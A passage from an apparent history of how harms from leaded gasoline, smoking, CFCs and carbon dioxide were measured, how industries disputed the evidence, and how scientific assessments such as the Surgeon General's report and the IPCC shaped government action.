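| 10 to 20 | 1.9 |
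| 20 to 30 | 1.1 |

More than half of the damage came at the lowest levels. A later correction of errors in the data changed these estimates only slightly. By these estimates, a study that made Kehoe's mistake by comparing children at 30 micrograms with "normal" children at 10 would find a loss of three points and miss the 3.9 points that the normal children had already lost. The highest level officials considered acceptable for children fell from 60 micrograms in 1970 to 10 in 1991 (Adler, *Questioning Lead Standards*, 2005).

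Nobody had yet shown how much of this lead came from gasoline, since children also swallowed it in paint, dust, water and food. A general survey of Americans' health happened to take blood samples from 1976 to 1980, as the use of leaded gasoline was falling. The survey covered 27,801 people, and LEAD Action News reports that the government tested 9,933 of them for lead. In preliminary figures from the US public health agency CDC, average blood lead fell from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre, or 37 per cent. It fell in both sexes and in every race and age group. CDC's analysts found that the drop was not explained by the season, the mix of places and incomes, laboratory error or chance.

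Over the same four years, according to Needleman and Gee, the amount of lead used in making gasoline fell by half. If nothing else had changed, gasoline would, by simple proportion, have been the source of about three-quarters of the lead in Americans' blood. An experiment in Turin suggested a share of about 30 per cent. Refiners there used lead from Broken Hill in Australia, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes, and the estimate came from the change in residents' blood after the refiners stopped using it. The Turin figure is probably too low, because people also ate food from other regions and still carried older lead in their bones. The American figure may be too high, because other sources of lead were shrinking too. Both were far higher than the industry had conceded, and American regulators later relied on the survey when they tightened the limits.

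### Smokers and non-smokers

In England and Wales, 612 people died of lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis could explain some of the increase, and researchers also suspected car exhaust and tarred roads. Richard Doll, who later studied the asbestos workers in Rochdale, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out to find the cause, with money from the Medical Research Council, a British public body.

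They used a case-control design, which starts from people who already have a disease and looks backward. The obvious alternative is to follow healthy people until some fall ill, but that takes years when the disease is uncommon. From 1948, interviewers in twenty London hospitals questioned patients with lung cancer about their past smoking. For each one they also questioned a patient of the same sex and similar age who was in hospital for something other than cancer. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill's first report, has these counts for men:

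| | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |
| Total | 649 | 649 |

At first sight the two columns are much alike, because 99.7 per cent of the men with lung cancer smoked and so did 95.8 per cent of the others. The table cannot give the risk that a smoker will get lung cancer either, since Doll and Hill decided how many people of each kind to interview. It can give the odds ratio, which compares the odds of having smoked in the two groups:

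- odds among lung cancer patients = 647 ÷ 2 = 323.5
- odds among other patients = 622 ÷ 27 = 23.0
- odds ratio = 323.5 ÷ 23.0 = 14.0

When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so the smokers among these men had about fourteen times the non-smokers' risk of lung cancer. Of the women with lung cancer, 41 smoked and 19 did not, while of those without it, 28 smoked and 32 did not. That gives a lower odds ratio of about 2.5, probably because fewer women had smoked heavily for decades.

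The figure of fourteen depends heavily on the two men with lung cancer who were non-smokers. Had there been four, the ratio would have been about seven. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 59, and even the bottom of that range is a large effect. The risk also increased with the amount smoked. Among the men with lung cancer, 168 smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 84 of the men without the disease.

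Interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. But some patients whom doctors had first diagnosed with lung cancer turned out to have something else. The same interviewers had asked them the same questions, and their smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group. The comparison patients were ill too, some with heart and chest diseases that smoking also causes, so like Kehoe's controls, they would have made the harm look smaller than it was.

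In October 1951, Doll and Hill next wrote to every doctor on the British medical register. About 40,000 replied with details of their smoking, and the researchers followed them to see what they died of. Because the doctors in this cohort study described their smoking before they fell ill, a diagnosis could not influence what they remembered. The first results came in 1954. Among the older men, 36 had died of lung cancer, and none of the 36 was a non-smoker.

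The study continued for fifty years and measured death rates, which the hospital interviews could not do. Among male doctors, lung cancer killed about 0.17 per thousand lifelong non-smokers each year and about 2.5 per thousand current smokers, nearly fifteen times the rate. Heart disease and other illnesses killed many more smokers than lung cancer did, and men who had smoked all their lives died about ten years earlier than men who had never smoked. Those who stopped at 50 regained about six of those years. The risk depended on when a man stopped, which is hard to explain by the statistician R. A. Fisher's earlier suggestion that some people might inherit both a taste for tobacco and a tendency to lung cancer.

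### The ozone hole

People had to know that CFCs were in the air before they could worry about them reaching the stratosphere. In 1957 the British chemist James Lovelock invented the electron capture detector, in which a weak radioactive source sends a steady current of electrons through a gas. Molecules containing chlorine capture some of the electrons, so the current drops, and the size of the drop shows how many of those molecules are present. The device can detect them at concentrations of a few parts per trillion.

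Lovelock took an electron capture detector on a research ship from Britain to Antarctica and back in 1971–72. He found CFC-11, a gas commonly used in spray cans, all along the route, at an average of about 50 parts per trillion. That roughly matched the total amount industry had released, so almost nothing was removing the gas from the air. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that it presented "no conceivable hazard", which was reasonable as a judgment about the risk of breathing it.

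Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about these measurements and wondered where the gas would end up. He and Mario Molina worked out the answer in a paper in *Nature* in June 1974. The gas would rise to the stratosphere, where the chlorine it released would destroy ozone in two reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Estimates of the eventual damage rose and fell as chemists revised the reaction rates, and by 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences expected a global ozone loss of only 2 to 4 per cent.

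The British Antarctic Survey had meanwhile been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since 1956. Its instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly than the other. Through the 1960s the October average stayed near 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at ground level, and then it began to fall. Joe Farman suspected that the ageing instrument was faulty and sent out a replacement, which gave the same result. In May 1985 Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone had fallen by about a third, to about 200 units, a drop that no model had come close to predicting.

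An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been mapping ozone over the whole planet since late 1978. Its software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors, and NASA kept them, contrary to a popular story that its computers were programmed to discard very low readings and so hid the hole for years. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared these with readings from the ground station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone and gave them reason to doubt the satellite, but the ground readings turned out to be wrong. The NASA team was preparing to present its findings when Farman's paper came out. The team then used the stored data to map a hole covering most of the continent.

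So the delay was perhaps a year, and it came more from a faulty cross-check than from careless programming. The satellite record also started too late to include many normal years, while Halley Bay had nearly thirty years of data. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low spring readings from Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but he showed only eleven months of data, and few people took notice.

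The Halley series proved that ozone was disappearing but could not prove that CFCs were the cause. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the same year.

### Keeling's record of carbon dioxide

Before 1958, published measurements of carbon dioxide in the air disagreed too much to show whether it was increasing. Some chemists sampled near cities and others near forests, and their methods differed. Many scientists also assumed that the oceans would absorb most of what people emitted.

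Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, put an infrared gas analyser at about 3,400 metres on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The analyser measured how much infrared light the air absorbed, and Keeling calibrated it regularly against gases of known composition. The wind sometimes brought gas from the volcano's vents or air from the forests below. Keeling excluded those hours by a fixed rule that kept only periods when the readings held steady.

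Keeling's first reading of carbon dioxide, in March 1958, was 313 parts per million. Within two years the record showed the gas falling each northern summer as plants grew and rising again in winter. Each year's average was also slightly higher than the last, and it rose from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to about 425 in 2024. The yearly increase is roughly half of what people emit, because oceans and forests absorb the rest. The US president's science advisers drew on Keeling's data for their 1965 warning about climate.

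Keeling's series did not extend back to before industrialisation. In the 1980s, researchers measured air trapped in Antarctic ice and found that the pre-industrial level was about 280 parts per million, so the level was already 13 per cent above that baseline in Keeling's first full year of data. Keeling had also measured only a cause of harm. His measurements could not show how much warming the extra carbon dioxide would produce, or how much that warming would hurt people.

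### Long series, clean baselines and independent money

| | Long series | Clean baseline | Money independent of the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | No national one until 1976 | Patterson's estimate, from 1965 | Very little until about 1970 |
| Tobacco | Doctors' study, from 1951 | Non-smokers, who were scarce | Yes |
| Ozone | Halley Bay, from 1956 | Readings from before the loss | Mostly |
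| Carbon dioxide | Mauna Loa, from 1958 | Ice cores, from the 1980s | Yes, but unreliable |

Lead lacked all three for forty years and had the longest recognition lag of the seven cases. Doll and Hill could do without a long series in 1950 because smokers remembered how much they had smoked, whereas nobody could have told an interviewer how much lead he had breathed. Their comparison also depended on how much men's habits varied, from no cigarettes to 25 or more a day. If every man in London had smoked the same amount, the comparison would have hidden the harm, as Kehoe's did.

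Some measurements were sound even though producers helped fund them. The American Petroleum Institute paid for part of Patterson's research but stopped after he published on lead, and chemical companies helped fund a network of stations that tracked CFCs from 1978. Kehoe's case was worse because the lead industry paid for almost all the research, so for decades nobody outside it had data good enough to expose his mistake.

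Public funding has a different weakness, because long series of measurements look dull while they are running. Budget cuts stopped Keeling's measurements for some weeks in 1964, and he spent much of his career defending them against officials who considered them routine. The series at Halley Bay and Mauna Loa both grew out of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of basic research, and the blood-lead samples came from a general health survey, so none of the three began as a search for the harm it helped to reveal.

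## How producers delayed action by disputing the evidence

A company whose product does slow harm does not have to win the scientific argument, because it gains from every year that officials treat the danger as an open question. *Ethyl*, a history of leaded gasoline (Kovarik, 2005), reports that Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who developed the fuel, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year. The industry later set up a laboratory to study lead with a first gift of $130,000, less than a day and a half of that projected income.

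Makers of lead additives, cigarettes and fossil fuels used some or all of these methods:

1. **Control the research.** A company pays for the studies, and so influences who does them, what they look for and what they publish.
2. **Demand proof of harm before any action.** This puts the burden of proof on people who have little money for research.
3. **Present absence of evidence as evidence of safety.** The claim that nobody has found any harm sounds reassuring even if nobody has looked.
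4. **Discredit the critics.** An attack on a scientist's competence or honesty casts doubt on the findings and warns off other scientists.

The methods work best together. If a company controls the research, evidence stays scarce and critics cannot meet the demand for proof.

### Warnings and deaths, 1922–1924

In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhaust would hang in the air of busy streets. Needleman and Gee report that the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered public health. Midgley replied for the company that it had given the question "very serious consideration", though it had no experimental data. He was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Four scientists had also written to General Motors, and one called tetraethyl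 lead "a creeping and malicious poison". Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals. The Bureau agreed to submit drafts for "comments, criticism and approval" to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil formed in 1924 to sell the lead additive. Bureau staff also had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in internal letters. The Bureau invited the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson to join the work, but he declined because General Motors was paying for it. Soon afterwards he lost his long-standing contract with the Bureau and another with Standard Oil.

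The concentrated additive was far more dangerous than the fuel. In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, became violent and began to hallucinate, and five died within days. At DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, so many men saw imaginary insects that workers called it the "house of butterflies". The New York Times' *Tetraethyl Lead Fatal to Makers* (1925) reported eight dead and 300 ill at Deepwater. Two more men had died at General Motors' plant in Dayton, bringing the total for the three plants to 15. Kovarik's highest figures add up to 19.

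A supervisor at Bayway suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the victims for ignoring instructions. On 31 October, with five men dead at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines published its report calling the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial disease, objected that the Bureau had ventilated the test animals' cages well and had not let dust accumulate, conditions that made harm less likely to appear. Henderson suggested in a letter that the Bureau should have let the dust build up as it would in a garage, then kept animals in it for a few weeks.

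### The conference of May 1925

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel, and Henderson kept campaigning. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee place this prediction at the federal conference in May, but Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, traces it to a speech on 21 April 1925.

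The conference met in Washington for one day, on 20 May. The US Public Health Service's transcript, *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), records Cumming telling the delegates that no federal law let his service restrict the additive, even if it proved harmful. Ethyl had already suspended sales, so the delegates mainly argued over what proof should be required before sales resumed.

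Robert Kehoe, who had been studying the additive for the industry, reported that guinea pigs he had treated with leaded gasoline contained about as much lead as untreated ones. He explained that returned cans of the concentrated additive had been stored in the same room, and that dust from them had contaminated all the animals and spoiled the experiment. He still called it "certainly significant" that no animal showed signs of poisoning, apart from some miscarriages that he considered doubtful evidence. Henderson thought the accident showed how easily lead would spread wherever people handled it. Kehoe replied that the public would never be exposed to such conditions because gasoline contained only one part of lead in 1,300.

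Henderson also estimated the dose on a busy street, using carbon monoxide as a tracer for exhaust:

- air breathed in ten hours = about 4,500 litres
- carbon monoxide in that air, at 1 part in 10,000 = 0.45 litres
- lead in the exhaust = about 1.25 milligrams for each litre of carbon monoxide
- lead inhaled = 0.45 × 1.25 = about half a milligram a day

He cited an estimate that one milligram of lead a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. His own figure assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, a proportion he acknowledged was too high for the cars of the time.

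Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department reported that inspectors there had found no illness among filling-station workers. Few people knew that Ethyl was paying him as a consultant. Henderson answered that 999 doctors in 1,000 would miss a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. In Danbury, Connecticut, he said, doctors had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in hatters whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

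Joseph Aub, a Harvard physician, calculated that adding lead to all the country's gasoline would release 50,000 tons of it a year, and he wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed. By 1973 American cars were emitting about four times that amount. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and argued that only proof of harm could justify giving it up. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, objected to calling it a gift of God because she knew of 11 men it had killed.

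Henderson then pointed out that the companies had asked him in March 1922 to investigate the additive. He had been willing, provided they did not dictate his work, and they had dropped the matter. Ethyl's representative replied that the company had since asked the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University to do studies.

Two health officials moved that sales stop until an expert committee reported. Howard was inclined to agree that resuming sales would be a mistake, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference making that decision. The delegates instead praised Ethyl's voluntary pause and asked for a committee of seven, funded only with public money. Ethyl therefore remained free to end the pause, although without a federal law the conference could not have forced the company to continue it.

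### What a study of 252 people could show

The committee's seven-month study found damaged red blood cells in some of the 252 people examined, but no obvious lead poisoning. Suppose that the fuel made a fraction *p* of exposed workers ill:

chance of seeing no cases among 252 people = (1 − *p*)²⁵²

That chance is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.2 per cent. Burnham had counted 767,000 drivers and garage workers who would breathe the exhaust all day, and 1.2 per cent of them is about 9,000 people. So the study could not rule out thousands of cases, even before allowing for illness that takes years to appear. Its actual statistical power was lower, because some of the 252 were included only for comparison.

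To estimate the wider public's exposure, the committee relied on Ethyl's own engine test, in which about 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and half of the rest ended up in the oil. Reid Hunt, a committee member who had earlier warned General Motors about the additive, used this result to make a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Philadelphia's air in 1977 contained at least 65 times as much. Many more cars were burning leaded fuel by then, but Kovarik also notes that an engine cannot keep storing lead indefinitely, so the test result could only have held for a new engine.

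In January 1926 the committee decided against a ban, on condition that regulations controlled how companies sold and used the fuel. It also urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money for long-term studies. One member, the Yale public health professor C.-E. A. Winslow, wanted to keep searching for less poisonous additives, but the final report left this out. The Public Health Service suggested a limit of three cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, and Ethyl accepted it voluntarily, which removed the pressure for regulations. The committee's doubts may have been sincere, but no public money came for studies to resolve them, so they helped the company as much as a deliberate delaying tactic would have.

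### Forty years of company science

Kehoe became the leading authority on lead while he was a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of the laboratory that the industry had paid for, and Ethyl's medical director. He treated contaminated people as unexposed, and he also argued that the body could cope with lead below a threshold. To find that threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years, and he set it at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. Doctors used his figure to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

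In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded gasoline, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. Yet nobody had done the long-term research that the 1926 committee considered necessary. Kehoe later maintained that no other air pollution problem had been studied so intensively, which may have been true, but the industry had paid for nearly all of the research.

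This changed when public money for research on lead became available around 1970. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting the 1973 rule at the US Environmental Protection Agency and stress how much it depended on independent scientists and research. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing among other things that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. They won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the Clean Air Act allowed regulators to prevent harm without waiting for proof that it had happened.

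### Attacks on Patterson and Needleman

After Clair Patterson published his estimate of natural lead levels in 1965, men from Ethyl visited him and, by his account, offered to fund research that would support their case. He refused. The Public Health Service then did not renew his research contract, and trustees of his university asked his department head to dismiss him, but he kept his job.

In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, formally accused Herbert Needleman of misconduct. They said he had selected the children in his 1979 study of teeth, and analysed their data, in ways that favoured his conclusion. They had seen his data while working as expert witnesses for companies that the government was suing over lead waste in Utah. Needleman was a witness for the government in the same case.

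A University of Pittsburgh inquiry found no fraud but recommended a full investigation. Needleman insisted on a public hearing, and in 1992 the hearing board cleared him of misconduct. A federal office reached the same conclusion in 1994. The reviewers did find errors in his account of how he had chosen the children, and he published a correction, but his main finding stood.

Some of the criticism was legitimate. An Environmental Protection Agency panel had questioned Needleman's methods in 1983, and he reanalysed his data in response. The misconduct charge was much more damaging, because it took years of work from him and threatened his career over faults that a correction could fix.

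### The cigarette makers' research committee

Unlike the lead industry, American cigarette makers could not control the research from the start, because independent scientists had already linked smoking to lung cancer. In late 1953 another group reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused tumours. The heads of the main companies met in New York that December and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

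On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to distribute research grants. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist who thought heredity was a major cause of cancer. Scientists who received grants could publish their results, so the committee looked much more open than the Bureau of Mines contract. But much of the money went to basic research on cancer and other diseases, which was often useful but unlikely to settle whether smoking caused them. The companies could then point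 to the continuing research as a sign that scientists were still undecided.

In private, the industry's scientists had fewer doubts. In 1958, three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories and reported that nearly everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1969, five years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, an internal paper at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson stated the strategy explicitly: "Doubt is our product." It described doubt as the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. Outsiders learned of most such documents only decades later, largely through lawsuits.

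### Exxon's temperature projections

For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes searched internal documents and scientific papers for every temperature projection that scientists at the oil company Exxon had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They digitised the graphs and compared them with the temperatures that followed. They also made a comparison that adjusted for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels, because even a good climate model will give the wrong temperature if the emissions entered are wrong.

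Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, about the same as projections by university and government scientists. Supran and his colleagues also calculated a skill score, which for a steady trend works out roughly as:

skill = 1 − (size of the error in the trend ÷ observed trend)

If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.25°C would score 1 − (0.05 ÷ 0.20), or 75 per cent. A projection of no warming would score zero. Exxon's projections averaged about 72 per cent.

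In 2000 the company, by then ExxonMobil, ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science", which stressed how little scientists knew about human influence on the climate. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Its scientists used much the same models as other researchers and published some of their results, so the company was not concealing a discovery that only it had made. Nobody in 1982 could have known how accurate the projections would turn out to be, and an executive could reasonably have doubted them. By 2000 the company could check them against nearly two more decades of temperature records, which makes the doubt much harder to defend.

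### Telling delay from honest doubt

People who ask for more evidence are often sincere, and sometimes they are right. Henderson himself made a serious mistake in October 1924 when, according to *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, he at first thought the public would be exposed to tetraethyl lead at full strength. The fuel diluted it about a thousand to one. The diet-food industry had a financial interest in fighting the American restrictions on saccharin in 1977, but later research supported its doubts about the rat studies. R. A. Fisher took consulting fees from tobacco companies, but his idea that heredity might explain the link between smoking and cancer was a testable hypothesis.

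A financial interest is therefore a reason to check a claim, but does not show that it is false. How a company treats the evidence it asks for is more informative. Ethyl called for facts in 1925 after its parent companies had declined to let Henderson investigate freely, and it had a say over what the Bureau of Mines published. An honest doubter would want independent scientists to do the study and publish whatever they found. Officials can check early, from contracts and funding, whether a company allows this, whereas private memos that contradict its public position tend to come out after the harm has occurred.

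Another sign is whether the company commits in advance to what evidence would change its position. Kehoe told the 1925 conference that sales would stop "from that moment" if anyone demonstrated a real hazard, but he did not specify what would count as a demonstration. Half a century later, Ethyl was in court defending the additive. In the company's favour, Ethyl did suspend sales while the committee worked, which a firm interested only in delay would have resisted.

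Officials can limit the damage without judging anyone's motives by paying for the study themselves, setting a deadline, and deciding in advance which results will lead to which restrictions. The delegates in 1925 asked for public money and a deadline, but only for the first seven months of research that needed to last decades.

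## Scientific assessments and the case of climate change

A company can dispute a harm for years partly because a single study rarely settles the question. Doll and Hill's 1950 hospital interviews were good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, but a minister who wanted to wait could find a statistician who disagreed. Waiting is harder to defend after a scientific assessment, which reviews all the relevant studies together.

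Researchers usually choose the question for a study and collect the data themselves. Scientific assessments rarely involve collecting data, and their mandate comes from someone who has a decision to make or wants to influence one. Most readers cannot check the evidence themselves, so their trust in an assessment depends heavily on who wrote it and who chose the writers. Review is also much wider than for a journal paper, which typically goes to two or three specialists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, received 78,007 comments on drafts of its 2021 report on the physical science. Assessment authors use graded wording to distinguish settled findings from probable ones. Governments then have to respond in some way, even if they decide to do nothing.

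### The Royal College of Physicians, 1962

The Medical Research Council told the British government in 1957 that smoking caused lung cancer, and a junior health minister endorsed the finding in Parliament that June. The health ministry left it to local authorities to warn people. These authorities spent £3,624 on educational material between 1956 and 1960, according to an Atlantic Monthly article from the time, while the tobacco industry spent £38 million on advertising.

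The push for an assessment came partly from inside the ministry. Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, describes how George Godber, the deputy chief medical officer, grew frustrated with his department's inactivity and invited the chest physician Charles Fletcher to lunch. They took the idea to Robert Platt, president of the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors. The College had refused a similar request in 1956 because its then president doubted that it should advise the public. Platt had recently given up chain-smoking, according to the College's *Smoke signals*, and he agreed.

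Platt and Fletcher chose the committee through their professional networks. The College had asked for a report on smoking and air pollution together, but the committee set air pollution aside because the evidence on it differed in quality and might distract from the argument about cigarettes. Imperial Tobacco's chief statistician supplied figures, and the manufacturers saw the report informally before publication.

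The Royal College of Physicians' *Smoking and health* (1962) came out in March. The committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer and that heavy cigarette smokers might have 30 times the death rate of non-smokers, as NZPA-Reuter's *Report Shows Ratio Of Smoking & Lung Cancer* told readers that day. It also listed seven steps that the government could take:

1. educate the public
2. restrict sales to children
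3. restrict advertising
4. raise tobacco taxes
5. inform smokers about tar and nicotine levels
6. restrict smoking in public places
7. open clinics for people who want to stop

Fletcher had insisted on printing 10,000 copies when the College wanted 5,000, and they sold out within days.

Ministers accepted the science but did little about it. Tobacco taxes brought in £850 million a year, and the Treasury fought a proposal to tax cigarettes more heavily than pipes and cigars. Officials argued that higher taxes would penalise the poor and damage tobacco-growing economies such as Rhodesia's. Lord Hailsham, who chaired the cabinet committee on smoking, assured the industry that the government did not want to cause "any catastrophic change in smoking habits". The government banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971.

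Pollock and Bates (2002), in *Forty Fatal Years*, describe the four decades after the report as a time of "death, disease and government inactivity". Berridge is more forgiving, arguing that governments of the 1960s began to accept a duty that earlier governments had resisted, to persuade people to look after their health. But about 45 per cent of British adults still smoked in 1974.

### The Surgeon General's committee, 1964

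The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced a similar inquiry three months after the British report. He expected the tobacco industry to attack any panel he chose, so he sent about 150 names to medical bodies, federal agencies and the industry's trade association, and let each of them veto any name without giving a reason. He also excluded everyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Half of the ten scientists he appointed were smokers.

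The committee had no experiment on people to rely on, so it needed a way to decide when a statistical association shows a cause. It used five criteria:

- **Consistency:** studies with different methods and populations find the same association.
- **Strength:** the exposed group has a much higher risk, and preferably the risk rises with the dose.
- **Specificity:** the exposure goes with a particular disease more than with others.
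- **Timing:** the exposure comes before the disease.
- **Coherence:** the association fits what else is known, such as the rise in lung cancer some decades after the rise in smoking.

The committee treated these as aids to judgement, and no single criterion was enough to prove a cause. It combined seven studies that had followed more than 1.1 million men, and compared deaths among cigarette smokers with the number expected if they had died at the same rates as non-smokers:

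mortality ratio = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

- lung cancer: 1,833 ÷ 170 = 10.8
- coronary heart disease: 11,177 ÷ 6,431 = 1.7

Heart disease accounted for nearly three times as many extra deaths among smokers as lung cancer (4,746 against 1,663). But smokers died of heart disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, compared with 10.8 times for lung cancer, and other differences between the two groups could explain the smaller ratio much more easily. The committee declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men. It considered it unproven that smoking caused heart disease, but thought it more prudent to assume so than to wait until no uncertainty remained. Later research showed that smoking does cause heart disease.

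Terry released the report on a Saturday in January 1964, partly to avoid upsetting the stock market. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 3.5 per cent that year, but regained more than half of that loss by 1966. Congress required a warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous", and the same law stopped federal and state agencies from requiring anything stronger for several years. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 25 per cent in 1990, and is now roughly 10 per cent. Taxes, indoor smoking bans and lawsuits contributed to that decline, so it is uncertain how much of it was due to the report.

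### The Royal Commission on lead, 1983

A British assessment of lead got a much faster response. In 1980 a committee appointed by the health department had attributed only about 10 per cent of people's lead intake to petrol, and had overlooked lead from the air that settled on crops. It recommended reducing the lead in petrol but not removing it. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of independent experts, then took up the subject.

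The Commission recommended a move to unleaded petrol without claiming to know whether everyday exposure to lead lowered children's intelligence, which researchers were still disputing. It based the recommendation on the amount of lead in an average person's blood, which was already about a quarter of the level at which signs of poisoning can appear. It considered this margin too small for a poison that everybody carried.

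The Commission published its report in April 1983, and the Environment Secretary, Tom King, accepted the recommendation within half an hour. A campaign group, CLEAR, had been preparing the public for two years, and drivers in Japan and the United States were already using unleaded fuel. A general election was less than two months away, which may also have helped. Unleaded petrol did not reach British filling stations until 1986, and leaded petrol stayed on general sale until the end of 1999.

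### Why the ozone panels worked

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, examined the ozone assessments in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In the 1970s and early 1980s, several national bodies published their own assessments, and governments could cite whichever suited them. In 1985, about 150 scientists contributed to an international assessment sponsored by NASA, two UN agencies and others. It established that sustained growth in CFC emissions would cause large ozone losses, though it did not settle how large. Governments could therefore no longer use scientific disagreement to justify unlimited growth in emissions. Parson argued that narrowing the dispute in this way helped negotiators agree on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs.

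Parson gave as much weight to the panels that assessed technical options after 1987. Companies that used CFCs had to find substitutes, so they had a reason to send their engineers to the panels. The engineers considered one use at a time, such as cleaning circuit boards or blowing foam, and judged how much each industry could cut and how soon. Governments used these judgements to tighten the treaty, and the stricter limits gave companies more reason to take part.

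That explanation is persuasive, but the ozone problem was also easier to solve than most. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and substitutes for most uses existed or were close to ready. We cannot tell from one success how much the panels' design mattered compared with these advantages. The technical panels also did their best work after a binding rule was in place, so their success is weak evidence that assessing options can lead to such a rule.

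### Climate predictions before the IPCC

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. He expected the doubling to take thousands of years and thought that a warmer climate would be pleasant. The British engineer Guy Callendar compiled temperature records in 1938 and argued that the world was already warming because of fossil fuels, but few meteorologists believed him. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald produced a more complete calculation, which gave about 2.3°C of warming for a doubling.

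In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, reviewed the available models and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Exxon's scientists were starting to make similar projections. The IPCC's 2021 estimate was 2.5 to 4°C, which is within the 1979 range.

Official acceptance of climate change could be dated to Charney's report in 1979, rather than to the first IPCC report in 1990 as is usual, because a report from the same academy counts as acceptance in the CFC case. The earlier date shortens the recognition lag from 25 years to 14 and lengthens the decision lag from 36 years to 47 so far. The longer decision lag fits the evidence better, because governments had a competent estimate of the danger in 1979 and did not act on it.

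### How the IPCC works

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, who work unpaid and review published research in three groups, one each for the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to reduce emissions. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors must agree that each line is consistent with the underlying chapters.

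| | Ozone panels | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a treaty | The Montreal Protocol requires regular assessments | Set up four years before the first climate treaty |
| Who approves the scientific summary | Scientists | Governments, by consensus, with the authors |
| Who assesses technical options | Experts from industry, government and universities, use by use | Mostly academics, from published studies of whole sectors and economies |
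| Advice on what to do | Technical panels can make recommendations | The IPCC describes options but does not recommend any |

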